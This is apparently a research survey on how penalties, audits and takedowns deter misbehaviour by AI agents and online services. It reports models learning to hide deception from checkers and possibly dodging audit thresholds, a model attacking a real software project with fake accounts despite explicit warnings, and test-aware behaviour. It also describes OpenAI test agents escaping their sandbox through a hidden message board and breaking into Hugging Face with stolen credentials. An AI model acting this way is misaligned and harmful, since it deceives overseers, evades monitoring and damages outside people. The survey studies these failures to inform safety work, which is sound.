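The pattern has clear exceptions, such as o3-mini at medium effort, which always chose sanctions. It also doesn't show that sanctions produced the cooperation, since GPT-4o never punished anyone and had no free riders. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, and a reward only moved 1 unit from the giver to the receiver. These models are now long out of date, and Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect without a mechanism whether or not they reason at length.

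### Leaders who can take bribes

Giving one player the job of punishing stops everyone from waiting for somebody else to pay for it, but that player can be bribed. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 public-goods games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each group had five agents with 10 points a round, and one of them, the leader, could fine the others. In some games the members could also send the leader money.

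When Luna leaders had only their own earnings to maximise, they fined free riders an average of 7.7 if they offered the leader nothing and 1.8 if they offered something. This can reverse the incentive to contribute. Suppose each point in the pot returns 0.5 to every member, so an agent gains 5 by keeping its 10 points. A fine of 7.7 would leave it 2.7 worse off than if it had contributed, but a bribe of 1 and a fine of 1.8 would leave it 2.2 better off. When their instructions put the group's earnings first, Luna leaders imposed lower fines but still favoured free riders who offered money, fining them 0.7, compared with 2.3 for those who offered nothing.

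Baltaji and Varshney calculate the group's earnings as the points everyone starts with, plus the gains from the pot, minus the fines, which nobody receives. Bribes cancel out because one member's loss is another's gain, so any harm to the group's earnings comes from their effect on contributions. When Luna groups with self-interested leaders could make payments, members contributed 16.5% less and the group earned 8.4% less.

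Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines raised the loss to 20.2%. Free riders who had paid the leader and escaped a fine did the same again 94% of the time, compared with 75% when the record was private. Perhaps members learned from the public record that bribery worked, since publishing it gave them no way to replace the leader.

Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered bribes, but self-interested Haiku leaders imposed 26% more in fines once payments were possible. Contributions fell despite the higher fines, and groups earned 11.5% less. Fines can therefore leave a group worse off even when the enforcer is honest, if they destroy more value than they protect.

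### Why the results conflict

In some of these games, penalties had little chance of deterring anyone. The cheating agents that Ng and Shen added could not change their behaviour, and neither could most of the scripted agents behind SWARM's results on taxes and audits. Teo's agents may not have known about the penalty when they chose. Behaviour changed most in the Cournot market, where firms saw their status each round, along with instructions for improving it.

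It also matters who punishes and who pays for enforcement. The Cournot program was free to use and had no stake in the outcome. By contrast, private punishment reduces the punisher's own payoff, a reporter can profit from false reports, and a bribed leader earns more by ignoring misbehaviour. In *Internal vs. External*, the groups that were reluctant to sanction their own members did propose penalties, but across 30 trials they always left enforcement to an administrator.

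The experiments also use different measures. Ng and Shen, like Baltaji and Varshney, subtract the cost of penalties from the group's gains, whereas the collusion score doesn't include it. Total profit fell by 16% in the enforced Cournot market, but that doesn't mean enforcement failed, because the people at risk were the buyers, who weren't players.

A mechanism that helps agents cooperate isn't always good for everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can be collusion against others. Two firms that wanted to divide a market could use a mediator to guarantee both sides of the bargain, and a contract with a penalty for breach would help them keep to the agreement.

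## Experiments that apply penalties during training

The agents in those games had fixed weights. A developer can also penalise a model during training, while its weights are still changing.

### How a low reward changes a model

Suppose a developer is training a trading model, which makes four attempts at the same sale. The model writes each attempt word by word, choosing each word according to probabilities that depend on its weights. Three attempts quote the true price and earn 50 points each. The fourth quotes a false price, makes a better sale and earns 80. If a checker catches the false price, the developer subtracts 100 points from that attempt. A common type of training algorithm then compares each attempt with the average of the group:

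| | Honest attempts earn | Deceptive attempt earns | Average | Honest, against average | Deceptive, against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker misses it | 50 | 80 | 57.5 | −7.5 | +22.5 |
| Checker catches it | 50 | −20 | 32.5 | +17.5 | −52.5 |

For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would make an attempt's words more or less likely. It then shifts all the weights slightly to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely. The further an attempt is from the average, the larger the shift. In the first row, the model becomes a little more likely to deceive the next customer, and in the second, a little less likely. Thousands of these steps can make deception common or rare.

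Because the algorithm compares each attempt with the average, a penalty sometimes has no effect. If all four attempts quote false prices and all four lose 100 points, none scores above the average, so the algorithm doesn't favour any of them. Training can reinforce honesty only if the model is occasionally honest already.

Unlike a fine mentioned in a running agent's instructions, a training penalty changes what the model tends to do, so the finished model doesn't need to fear or remember the penalty. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* that training "incentivizes" a behaviour only in the sense of making it more probable.

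### When a higher reward hides the same harm

The checker penalises only the deceptions it catches, so the reward can rise either because the model deceives less or because the checker catches a smaller share of its deceptions. Suppose the model makes 1,000 trades in each round of training. It earns one point for each trade and loses five for each detected deception, while each deception, detected or not, would cost a real customer 150.

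| | Deceptions | Share detected | Number detected | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 50% | 100 | 500 | 30,000 |
| Model deceives less | 40 | 50% | 20 | 900 | 6,000 |
| Model deceives as often, but less detectably | 200 | 10% | 20 | 900 | 30,000 |
| Model deceives more, and much less detectably | 400 | 5% | 20 | 900 | 60,000 |

A developer who sees only the reward and the number of detections cannot tell the last three rows apart. The developer could distinguish them by checking a random sample of trades with a slower, more reliable method that does not affect the reward. A sample of 100 would contain about 4, 20 or 40 deceptions, depending on the row. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to conceal it.

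### Fining unearned reward

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the gap between reward and quality. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Wang and colleagues trained several small reward models and compared their scores with "gold" scores from two larger ones, which they treated as the true quality. Economists use "rent-seeking" for gaining income without producing anything of value, so the researchers define

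rent = reward model's score − gold score

with both scores in standard deviations. An answer that scores 2.0 with the reward model and 0.5 on the gold scale has a rent of 1.5.

The researchers trained models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Without audits, 41% to 66% of the increase in the reward model's scores was rent. The gold scores levelled off but hardly fell, so the researchers called the rent mostly a transfer. "Transfer" is a loose term here, because the extra points are worth nothing to anyone.

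Some behaviour did get worse. Neither of the reward models used in this training checked facts. One, built on Alibaba's Qwen, rewarded confident detail, while the other, built on Meta's Llama, rewarded displays of diligence. The researchers asked the trained models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, and also asked them 300 ordinary factual questions:

| Model and training | Invented details | Correct on ordinary questions | No answer to ordinary questions |
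|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 83% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen, with Qwen reward model | 97% | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen, with Llama reward model | 17% | 21% | 67% |
| Llama, before | 95% | 35% | 21% |
| Llama, with Qwen reward model | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama, with Llama reward model | 30% | 2% | 98% |

The Llama reward model greatly reduced fabrication, but largely because the models stopped answering. They typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

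Wang and colleagues then added audits to the training of the Qwen model with the Qwen reward model. Each answer had a probability p of an audit. An unaudited answer kept its ordinary score, while an audited one received

reward = gold score − F × (rent above a tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5. The answer above, with a rent of 1.5, is then 1.0 over the limit. With F = 5 an audit lowers its reward from 2.0 to −4.5, and with F = 50 to −49.5.

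In the main comparison the researchers varied p and F in opposite directions, so that p × F was always 1. Becker's model predicts equal deterrence in that case for someone indifferent to risk. To measure quality, two other language models compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this stage of training:

| Condition | Answers audited | F | Comparisons won | Rent as a share of score gain |
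|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| Gold score without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare audits, heavy fine | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent audits, light fine | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Audits of suspicious answers | 8% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

(The last figure is negative because the gold score rose more than the reward model's score.)

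Rare, heavy fines halved the unearned share of the reward but barely improved the answers. More frequent audits improved them more, by an estimated 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Nearly all of the improvement came as the audit rate rose from 2% to 5%. Quadrupling the rate to 20% added only half a point.

This supports the view that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity, but the experiment didn't vary the two independently. Only one pair of conditions changes the fine while keeping the frequency of random audits the same. In that pair, with audits at 5%, adding the fine raised the win rate from 68.0% to 70.9%. No pair changes how often the model faces a random fine while keeping the fine, F, fixed.

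Frequent audits also supply more gold scores, which can improve a model without any fine. In the example above, the expected fine is 1 at both audit rates. But replacing the inflated score with the gold score lowers the answer's average reward by another 0.03 at a 2% audit rate and 0.30 at 20%, so frequent audits impose a larger total penalty. Wang and colleagues think gold scores explain only a small part of the effect, because gold scores alone added only 1.4 points at 5%. They didn't test gold scores alone at 20%, where they might have added more.

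The paper's main explanation for the advantage of frequent audits is statistical. Each training step used 512 answers, so the algorithm saw about 10 audited answers at a 2% audit rate and about 100 at 20%. The strongest push against any single answer was 28.7 with rare audits, 7.5 with frequent audits and 1.3 without audits. With rare audits, a few heavily fined answers therefore dominated each change in the weights. Human offenders may also respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, but impatience and misjudged risks can't explain the result here. The difference between rare and frequent audits might be smaller with an algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of answers.

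Among audits that checked only some answers, those aimed at suspicious answers achieved the best result, but they improved the answers no more per audit than randomly auditing 5% of answers. They also gave the model a threshold it could stay below to avoid an audit. The researchers found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference narrowly includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that the model was evading audits.

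A simpler penalty, which targeted long answers, lowered the win rate to 60.4%. Answer length was associated with rent, but the penalty shortened answers without improving them.

None of these figures measures harm. The closest thing to harm in the study is fabrication, but Wang and colleagues tested for it only in models trained without audits, so it's unclear whether the fines would have reduced it.

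### When a heavier penalty weakens the auditor

Agarwal and colleagues studied an auditor that is also in training. In their model, a solver can give a sound answer or a misleading one, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The solver gets some extra benefit from misleading answers, because ordinary training can favour a plausible guess over admitting ignorance. The auditor is rewarded for each misleading answer it catches, but is penalised for every check, and penalised more if the answer was sound.

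Suppose a misleading answer is worth 2 extra points to the solver, and getting caught costs it 4. Misleading answers then break even when the auditor checks half of all answers (0.5 × 4 = 2). Suppose also that the auditor earns 4 for a catch, pays 1 for each check and pays another 1 for checking a sound answer. Checking breaks even when 40% of answers are misleading, because 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 0. At these rates neither side gains by changing its behaviour. In general,

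share of answers checked = solver's extra benefit ÷ cost of getting caught

share of sound answers = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The solver's penalty does not appear in the second formula. Doubling it changes only how often the auditor checks:

| Cost of getting caught | Auditor's reward for a catch | Misleading answers | Answers checked | Misleading answers that escape |
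|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 50% | 20% of all answers |
| 8 | 4 | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 9 | 20% | 50% | 10% |

A heavier penalty thus leaves the amount of misbehaviour unchanged and lets more of it get past the auditor, while a larger reward for the auditor halves both amounts. This would not happen if the auditor checked a fixed share of answers whatever it found. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that training generally doesn't settle at this balance, so they propose changing the rewards repeatedly as the solver and auditor adapt.

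The experiment used programming problems and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. One copy of the model, the solver, either wrote code or abstained. Another, the auditor, could write a test to expose a bug in that code. A separate program chose among eight tables of rewards and penalties. It favoured tables that led to correct code and strongly disfavoured those that led to uncaught errors.

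The share of problems on which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. In three versions with fixed rewards, the share ended between 59.8% and 62.2%. One of those versions used the table from which the researchers had built the other options. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

A solver can also avoid submitting wrong code by abstaining, which means submitting no code at all. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the solver submitted wrong code 56.8% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a solver trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But it abstained much more and solved fewer problems. In a separate test that rewarded abstention, a solver trained without an auditor abstained almost every time, so it would have been of little use even though it rarely submitted wrong code.

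In *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post about the paper he co-wrote, Hazan (2026) argues that developers should design rewards and audits that make good behaviour the stable outcome, rather than relying only on a model having the right values. A commenter objected that this assumes a reliable way to check answers. Without one, developers have to hope that good behaviour carries over from the cases they can check. The commenter also suggested holding the rewards constant once the solver was performing well, to see whether its behaviour then got worse. This would help to show whether its good behaviour depends on the rewards continuing to change.

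### Training without penalties

Developers can also reduce misbehaviour without penalising it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Penalties that cover only the cases a developer has thought of might have the same weakness, though the study didn't compare these methods with penalties.

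An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to trace better behaviour to a particular kind of training. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model instead attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

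In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated responses from the internet. They restarted the task just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with 16 such edits. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when asked directly, it usually said an attack would harm a real person. The researchers suggest that its training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

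The same researchers also tested the models in 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. These rates count attempted attacks in a simulation, not harm, and they depend on the set-up. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked frequently in the replays of the original incident.

Anthropic may have changed many things between these models, and AISI had no detailed information about their training, so the comparison can't show which change mattered or whether it involved a penalty. An older model, Opus 4.8, attempted delivery in only 8% of runs, so the rates don't fall steadily with each newer model.

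The later Claude models also considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved well because they suspected a test, in which case they could behave worse elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

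The models' reasoning gives some evidence of a deeper change. When Mythos 5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, whereas the newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But a model might also write that because it suspects a test. To isolate the effect of a penalty, a developer would have to train two copies of a model identically except for the penalty, then compare them on tasks that neither recognises as a test.

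## Measurements of bans, takedowns and forfeited deposits online

Some online services leave records detailed enough for researchers to follow what happens after a ban or a police seizure. People run nearly all of the services in these studies, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI agents. But the services resemble agents in that they act through software, use names that are easy to replace, and can restart from a copy on another server. The main difference is that the person running a website may quit for fear of arrest, while an agent with no information about that risk will carry on.

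### Police action against attack services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called "booters" sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, often to gamers who want to knock an opponent offline.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), counted attacks over five years with decoy machines that imitate the servers booters exploit. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the trend and the season, then looked for periods that fell well below this:

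| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the biggest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Courts sentence the creators of the attack software Mirai (autumn 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
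| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found the drops first and then matched them to events, so some drops may have had other causes. They doubt that court cases have a consistent effect, because the results varied so much between countries.

Enforcement also moved some of the harm. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the closed services returned under a similar name. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same seizures using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only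 a temporary reduction.

A cheaper measure may have worked about as well in the UK. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while attacks on US targets kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined a common belief that booting was harmless and effectively legal, rather than making users recalculate their risk of punishment.

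### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 it seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had returned after the first seizure.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
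| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |

Most of the booters that returned kept their name and changed only the ending of their web address, but the new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Another 23 booters never came back after the first seizure. One operator wrote that the business had become risky and unsustainable.

The number of attacks fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks, although the operation was a success by the figures above. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures, and new small booters replaced some of the others.

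The seizures may not even have caused all of that fall, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Vu and colleagues modelled four separate counts of attacks. Converting their estimates into percentages allows a comparison with the previous Christmas, when there was no such takedown:

| Source of the count | After the December 2022 seizures | Around Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy machines | −39% | −37% |
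| AmpPot decoy machines | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, a security company (attack type common among booters) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own counters | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

Three of the four counts had fallen by about as much a year earlier. Vu and colleagues still think the takedown probably contributed, because 2022 was the only year when all four counts fell significantly, but they treat their estimates as an upper limit. The May 2023 seizures had no significant effect on any count. None of these figures measures damage, because a brief attack on a gamer counts the same as one that disrupts a school exam.

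Months after the first seizures, one customer's program was still contacting a seized booter about 500 times a day to order three-hour attacks, which the site could no longer carry out. Vu and colleagues suspect that the program belonged to a reseller who hadn't noticed the seizure. An AI agent with a revoked key might likewise keep repeating a forbidden request, harmlessly, until somebody gave it a new key.

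### Drug sellers who move to another market

Online drug markets are websites where pseudonymous sellers collect customer reviews, as on eBay. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) used Bitcoin payments to study 24 market closures. Police raids caused nine of them, and most of the others were scams in which the administrators stole their users' money. Total trade across all markets recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Within five days, the number of users trading elsewhere was 85% of the number who would normally have returned to the closed market.

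The users who moved had a median trade of about $3,900, ten times that of users who didn't move. Counting the users who disappeared would therefore overstate how much trade a closure prevented.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) followed only sellers in *Lost in the Dream?*, whereas ElBahrawy and colleagues don't separate sellers from buyers. In July 2017 the FBI closed AlphaBay, the leading market. Many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. The police collected users' messages and addresses for 27 days before closing Hansa and announcing the operation.

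Over those two months, 220 new sellers registered on the forum of a third market, Dream Market. The researchers traced 131 of them to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. Two-thirds of those 131 had kept both their username and the encryption key that proved who they were. This made them easier for police to trace, but they apparently thought keeping their reputation was worth the risk.

The other 89 had no traceable history. Some were probably new to the trade, but van Wegberg and Verburgh think many were old sellers who abandoned their reputations after learning that police had run Hansa. If so, the infiltration hurt sellers more than an ordinary closure would have, even if they kept selling. The study can't show how many stopped selling, because it covers only one of the markets they could have moved to.

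### When a new name costs nothing

A ban hurts a drug seller even if they return under a new name, because customers distrust sellers without reviews. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed what happens when anyone can discard a bad reputation by taking a new name.

In their model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, but if only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. With permanent names, players can refuse to cooperate with known cheats. But if names are free and everyone trusts newcomers, a player can get 2 every round by cheating and then changing names.

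One solution is to treat newcomers badly until they have a record of good behaviour, so that anyone who changes names has to start over. This also penalises honest newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, the group loses about 5% of what everyone would gain from full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement can do much better while people can change names freely.

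Platforms can also charge for new accounts. Suppose a trading agent gains 80 by deceiving a customer, who loses 150. The exchange proves half of all deceptions and bans the agent responsible each time, but the agent's operator can open a new account.

| What a new account requires | Cost to an honest newcomer | Expected cost of one deception |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ten days of restricted trading, costing 20 a day | 200 | 100 |
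| An entry fee of 200 | 200 | 100 |
| A deposit of 200, forfeited after a proven deception | 10 a year in lost interest, at 5% | 100 |

All three requirements make a single deception unprofitable, and the deposit does so at the lowest cost to honest operators. It could also compensate the customer when the exchange proves deception. But an honest operator with only 100 can't afford it, and lowering it to 100 would make deception profitable again, since the expected loss would be 50. Friedman and Resnick describe the same problem with entry fees, which can exclude poor users and still be too low to deter rich ones. They add that a deposit needs a central authority to decide who forfeits it.

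Speed is a bigger problem for software. If an agent can deceive 20 customers before the exchange proves any deception, its operator gains 1,600 and forfeits 200, while the customers lose 3,000. The exchange would have to limit how much an agent can do before its transactions are checked.

Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks who each person is and issues them only one identifier per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary can't tell which identifier belongs to whom. Someone who is banned can't return under a new identifier, and nobody has to pay a fee. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to each operator rather than each agent.

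### Forfeited deposits on Ethereum

Ethereum, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, has used automatic forfeiture since 2020. Programs called validators propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, and each must deposit at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks or votes could help create two versions of the record. Its signatures prove the violation, so no court is needed. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) explains that the system then removes the validator and destroys part of its deposit, which is called slashing. Because the ether is destroyed, slashing doesn't compensate anyone.

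*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. The system identified 81% of these violations within two minutes (ten of its 12-second time slots).

The penalty is usually small. Lido, a service that pools deposits, put the typical total at about 1.2 ETH, less than 4% of a 32 ETH deposit. It has since fallen, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported a loss of about 0.3 ETH for one validator in September 2025. But the penalty grows with the number of validators slashed around the same time, so a coordinated attack would lose each validator far more than an isolated mistake. According to *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023), slashed validators lose their whole deposits if a third of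 validators are involved.

Most known slashings look like mistakes. By February 2024, Ethereum had slashed 414 validators out of more than a million. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes all of them, as far as the company knows, to operational errors. In September 2025, Ankr had 39 validators slashed at once. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces this to a maintenance mistake that left the same keys running in two places, and Ankr confirmed that explanation. By June 2026, the total was 573 validators in 151 incidents, according to Rated's *Slashings*.

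The small number of violations doesn't establish that slashing deters them, because there is no comparable version of Ethereum without slashing. Operators may rarely have anything to gain from signing conflicting messages. Many also use software that refuses to sign them, which is prevention rather than deterrence, although fear of slashing is a good reason to install it.

Slashing also removes validators without removing their operators. Rated attributes 108 of the slashings to Kraken and 99 to Bitcoin Suisse, and each company still runs around 20,000 validators. Letting an operator continue is reasonable after an honest mistake, but a malicious operator with enough money could also return with new keys and deposits.

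Slashing does not cover other kinds of harm. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* studies attacks in which validators never break a slashing rule. Even when a violation is provable, the deposit can be far too small to deter it. In April 2023 a malicious validator exploited a flaw in widely used software and stole about $20 million from trading bots, according to Flashbots' *Post mortem*. A full deposit of 32 ETH was then worth roughly $60,000. A trading agent's lie to a customer would be even harder to penalise automatically, because someone would have to establish what was true.

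Deposits can create a new way to harm people. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* describes an attacker who gains control of a validator's keys and threatens to get the validator's deposit slashed unless the owner pays. If operators of AI agents were required to post bonds, anyone who could trick an agent into breaking a rule could extort its operator in the same way.

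### Account bans by AI companies

AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish reports about accounts they have banned for misuse. Like the number of seized domains, the number of banned accounts measures enforcement rather than harm.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts that people were using to write scam messages. If 500 of them open new accounts and 300 switch to another company's model, only 200 have stopped. The company could find some returning users by comparing payment details or patterns of use. It would not see the 300 who left unless other companies shared their data, and no company can watch people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. A better measure would be the total number of scam messages reaching victims, as the booter studies counted attacks from all sources.

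Bans on the agents themselves have the same weakness. In Johnson's design for a shared knowledge base, an agent's identity is only an access key, and losing it has few social consequences. Johnson therefore restricts newcomers, who have the least voting power, can't review other agents' work, and submit their own to a separate queue for closer checking. Johnson's simulation did not test the design's sanctions, so it is unclear how well they would work against agents that return under new keys.

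### What a suspension has to remove

A suspension incapacitates an agent only for as long as it takes the operator to replace what was lost:

| What the penalty removes | How the operator can resume |
|---|---|
| The access key | Get another key |
| The account or identity | Open a new account, unless the platform verifies who is behind it |
| Access to the model | Use another model or a downloaded copy |
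| The operator's own access | Act through another person or company |

Booters that returned in December 2022 took a median of 19 hours to do so. If an agent does 15,000 of harm a day and its operator replaces it 19 hours after it is suspended, the suspension prevents about 12,000 of harm.

This comparison may be too optimistic because the booters lost visitors when many customers didn't find their new addresses. An agent that contacts its own victims could resume its full activity as soon as it had a new key.

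Collier and colleagues point out that an arrest should at least stop the same person from starting a new booter the next day. But an AI agent that is already running could continue after its operator's arrest if it has a working key and money to pay for its computing. Police would also have to revoke the key or shut down the computer it runs on.

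## Legal cases and proposals for penalising owners and developers

Legal penalties target the people and companies behind an agent because they own assets that a court can take, and they consider past judgments when they plan new products. They can also rewrite the agent's instructions, retrain its model or withdraw it.

A court judgment comes after the harm, so at best it prevents later harm. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the damage, trace it to an agent's owner, prove a legal case and collect the money. The owner then has to respond by making its agents safer.

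Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on monitoring that would prevent $50 million in expected harm to outsiders. The percentages show how much of the harm gets through each step:

| | Noticed | Traced | Proven | Collected | Payments that monitoring would avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tracing and proof | 80% | 60% | 50% | 100% | $12 million |
| Better tracing and proof | 80% | 90% | 80% | 100% | $28.8 million |
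| The same, but the developer can pay only half | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | $14.4 million |

A developer that cares only about money buys the monitoring in the second case and not in the others.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on test problems searched for answers elsewhere. They set up a hidden message board, reached the internet through flaws in OpenAI's own systems, and found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. They then ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

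The AI evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor, also describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

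The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Many of them already had the answer they needed, but had read online that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so these agents kept misbehaving in the mistaken belief that it would help them.

Hugging Face had to detect the attack, stop it and work out what the agents had done. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI also had losses, since the agents took control of one of its research clusters and the company later delayed some of its training.

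Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help the site's users build cyber defences. He also wanted the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The request was for help with defence, so the $100 million shouldn't be read as an estimate of the damage.

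### Tracing and proving the case

In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know about it. They accidentally wiped the board while repairing the system. The tests then resumed, and the agents built another board.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by that date. A victim with a weaker security team might never have noticed the attack or learned whose agents were responsible.

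*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registering autonomous agents and giving them identities, which would help to trace agents that identify themselves. The agents in this case used other people's credentials, so a register alone would not have exposed them.

Liability is harder to prove when no human ordered the attack. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are therefore poorly suited to agents. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Writing from the insurers' side in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*,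 Douglas says that foreseeability and causation are both difficult to settle when models fail unpredictably.

OpenAI could argue that it had tested its isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Its opponents could point to the warning in May and to OpenAI's own finding that its current monitoring system, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The next company will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such an attack. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that the incident will make attacks by agents a foreseeable risk and so raise the level of care expected of companies.

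Even a victim with a good case may not sue. Delangue seemed to hint that Hugging Face was too small to fight the leading AI companies in court, according to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). The group LASST has sued OpenAI, which calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

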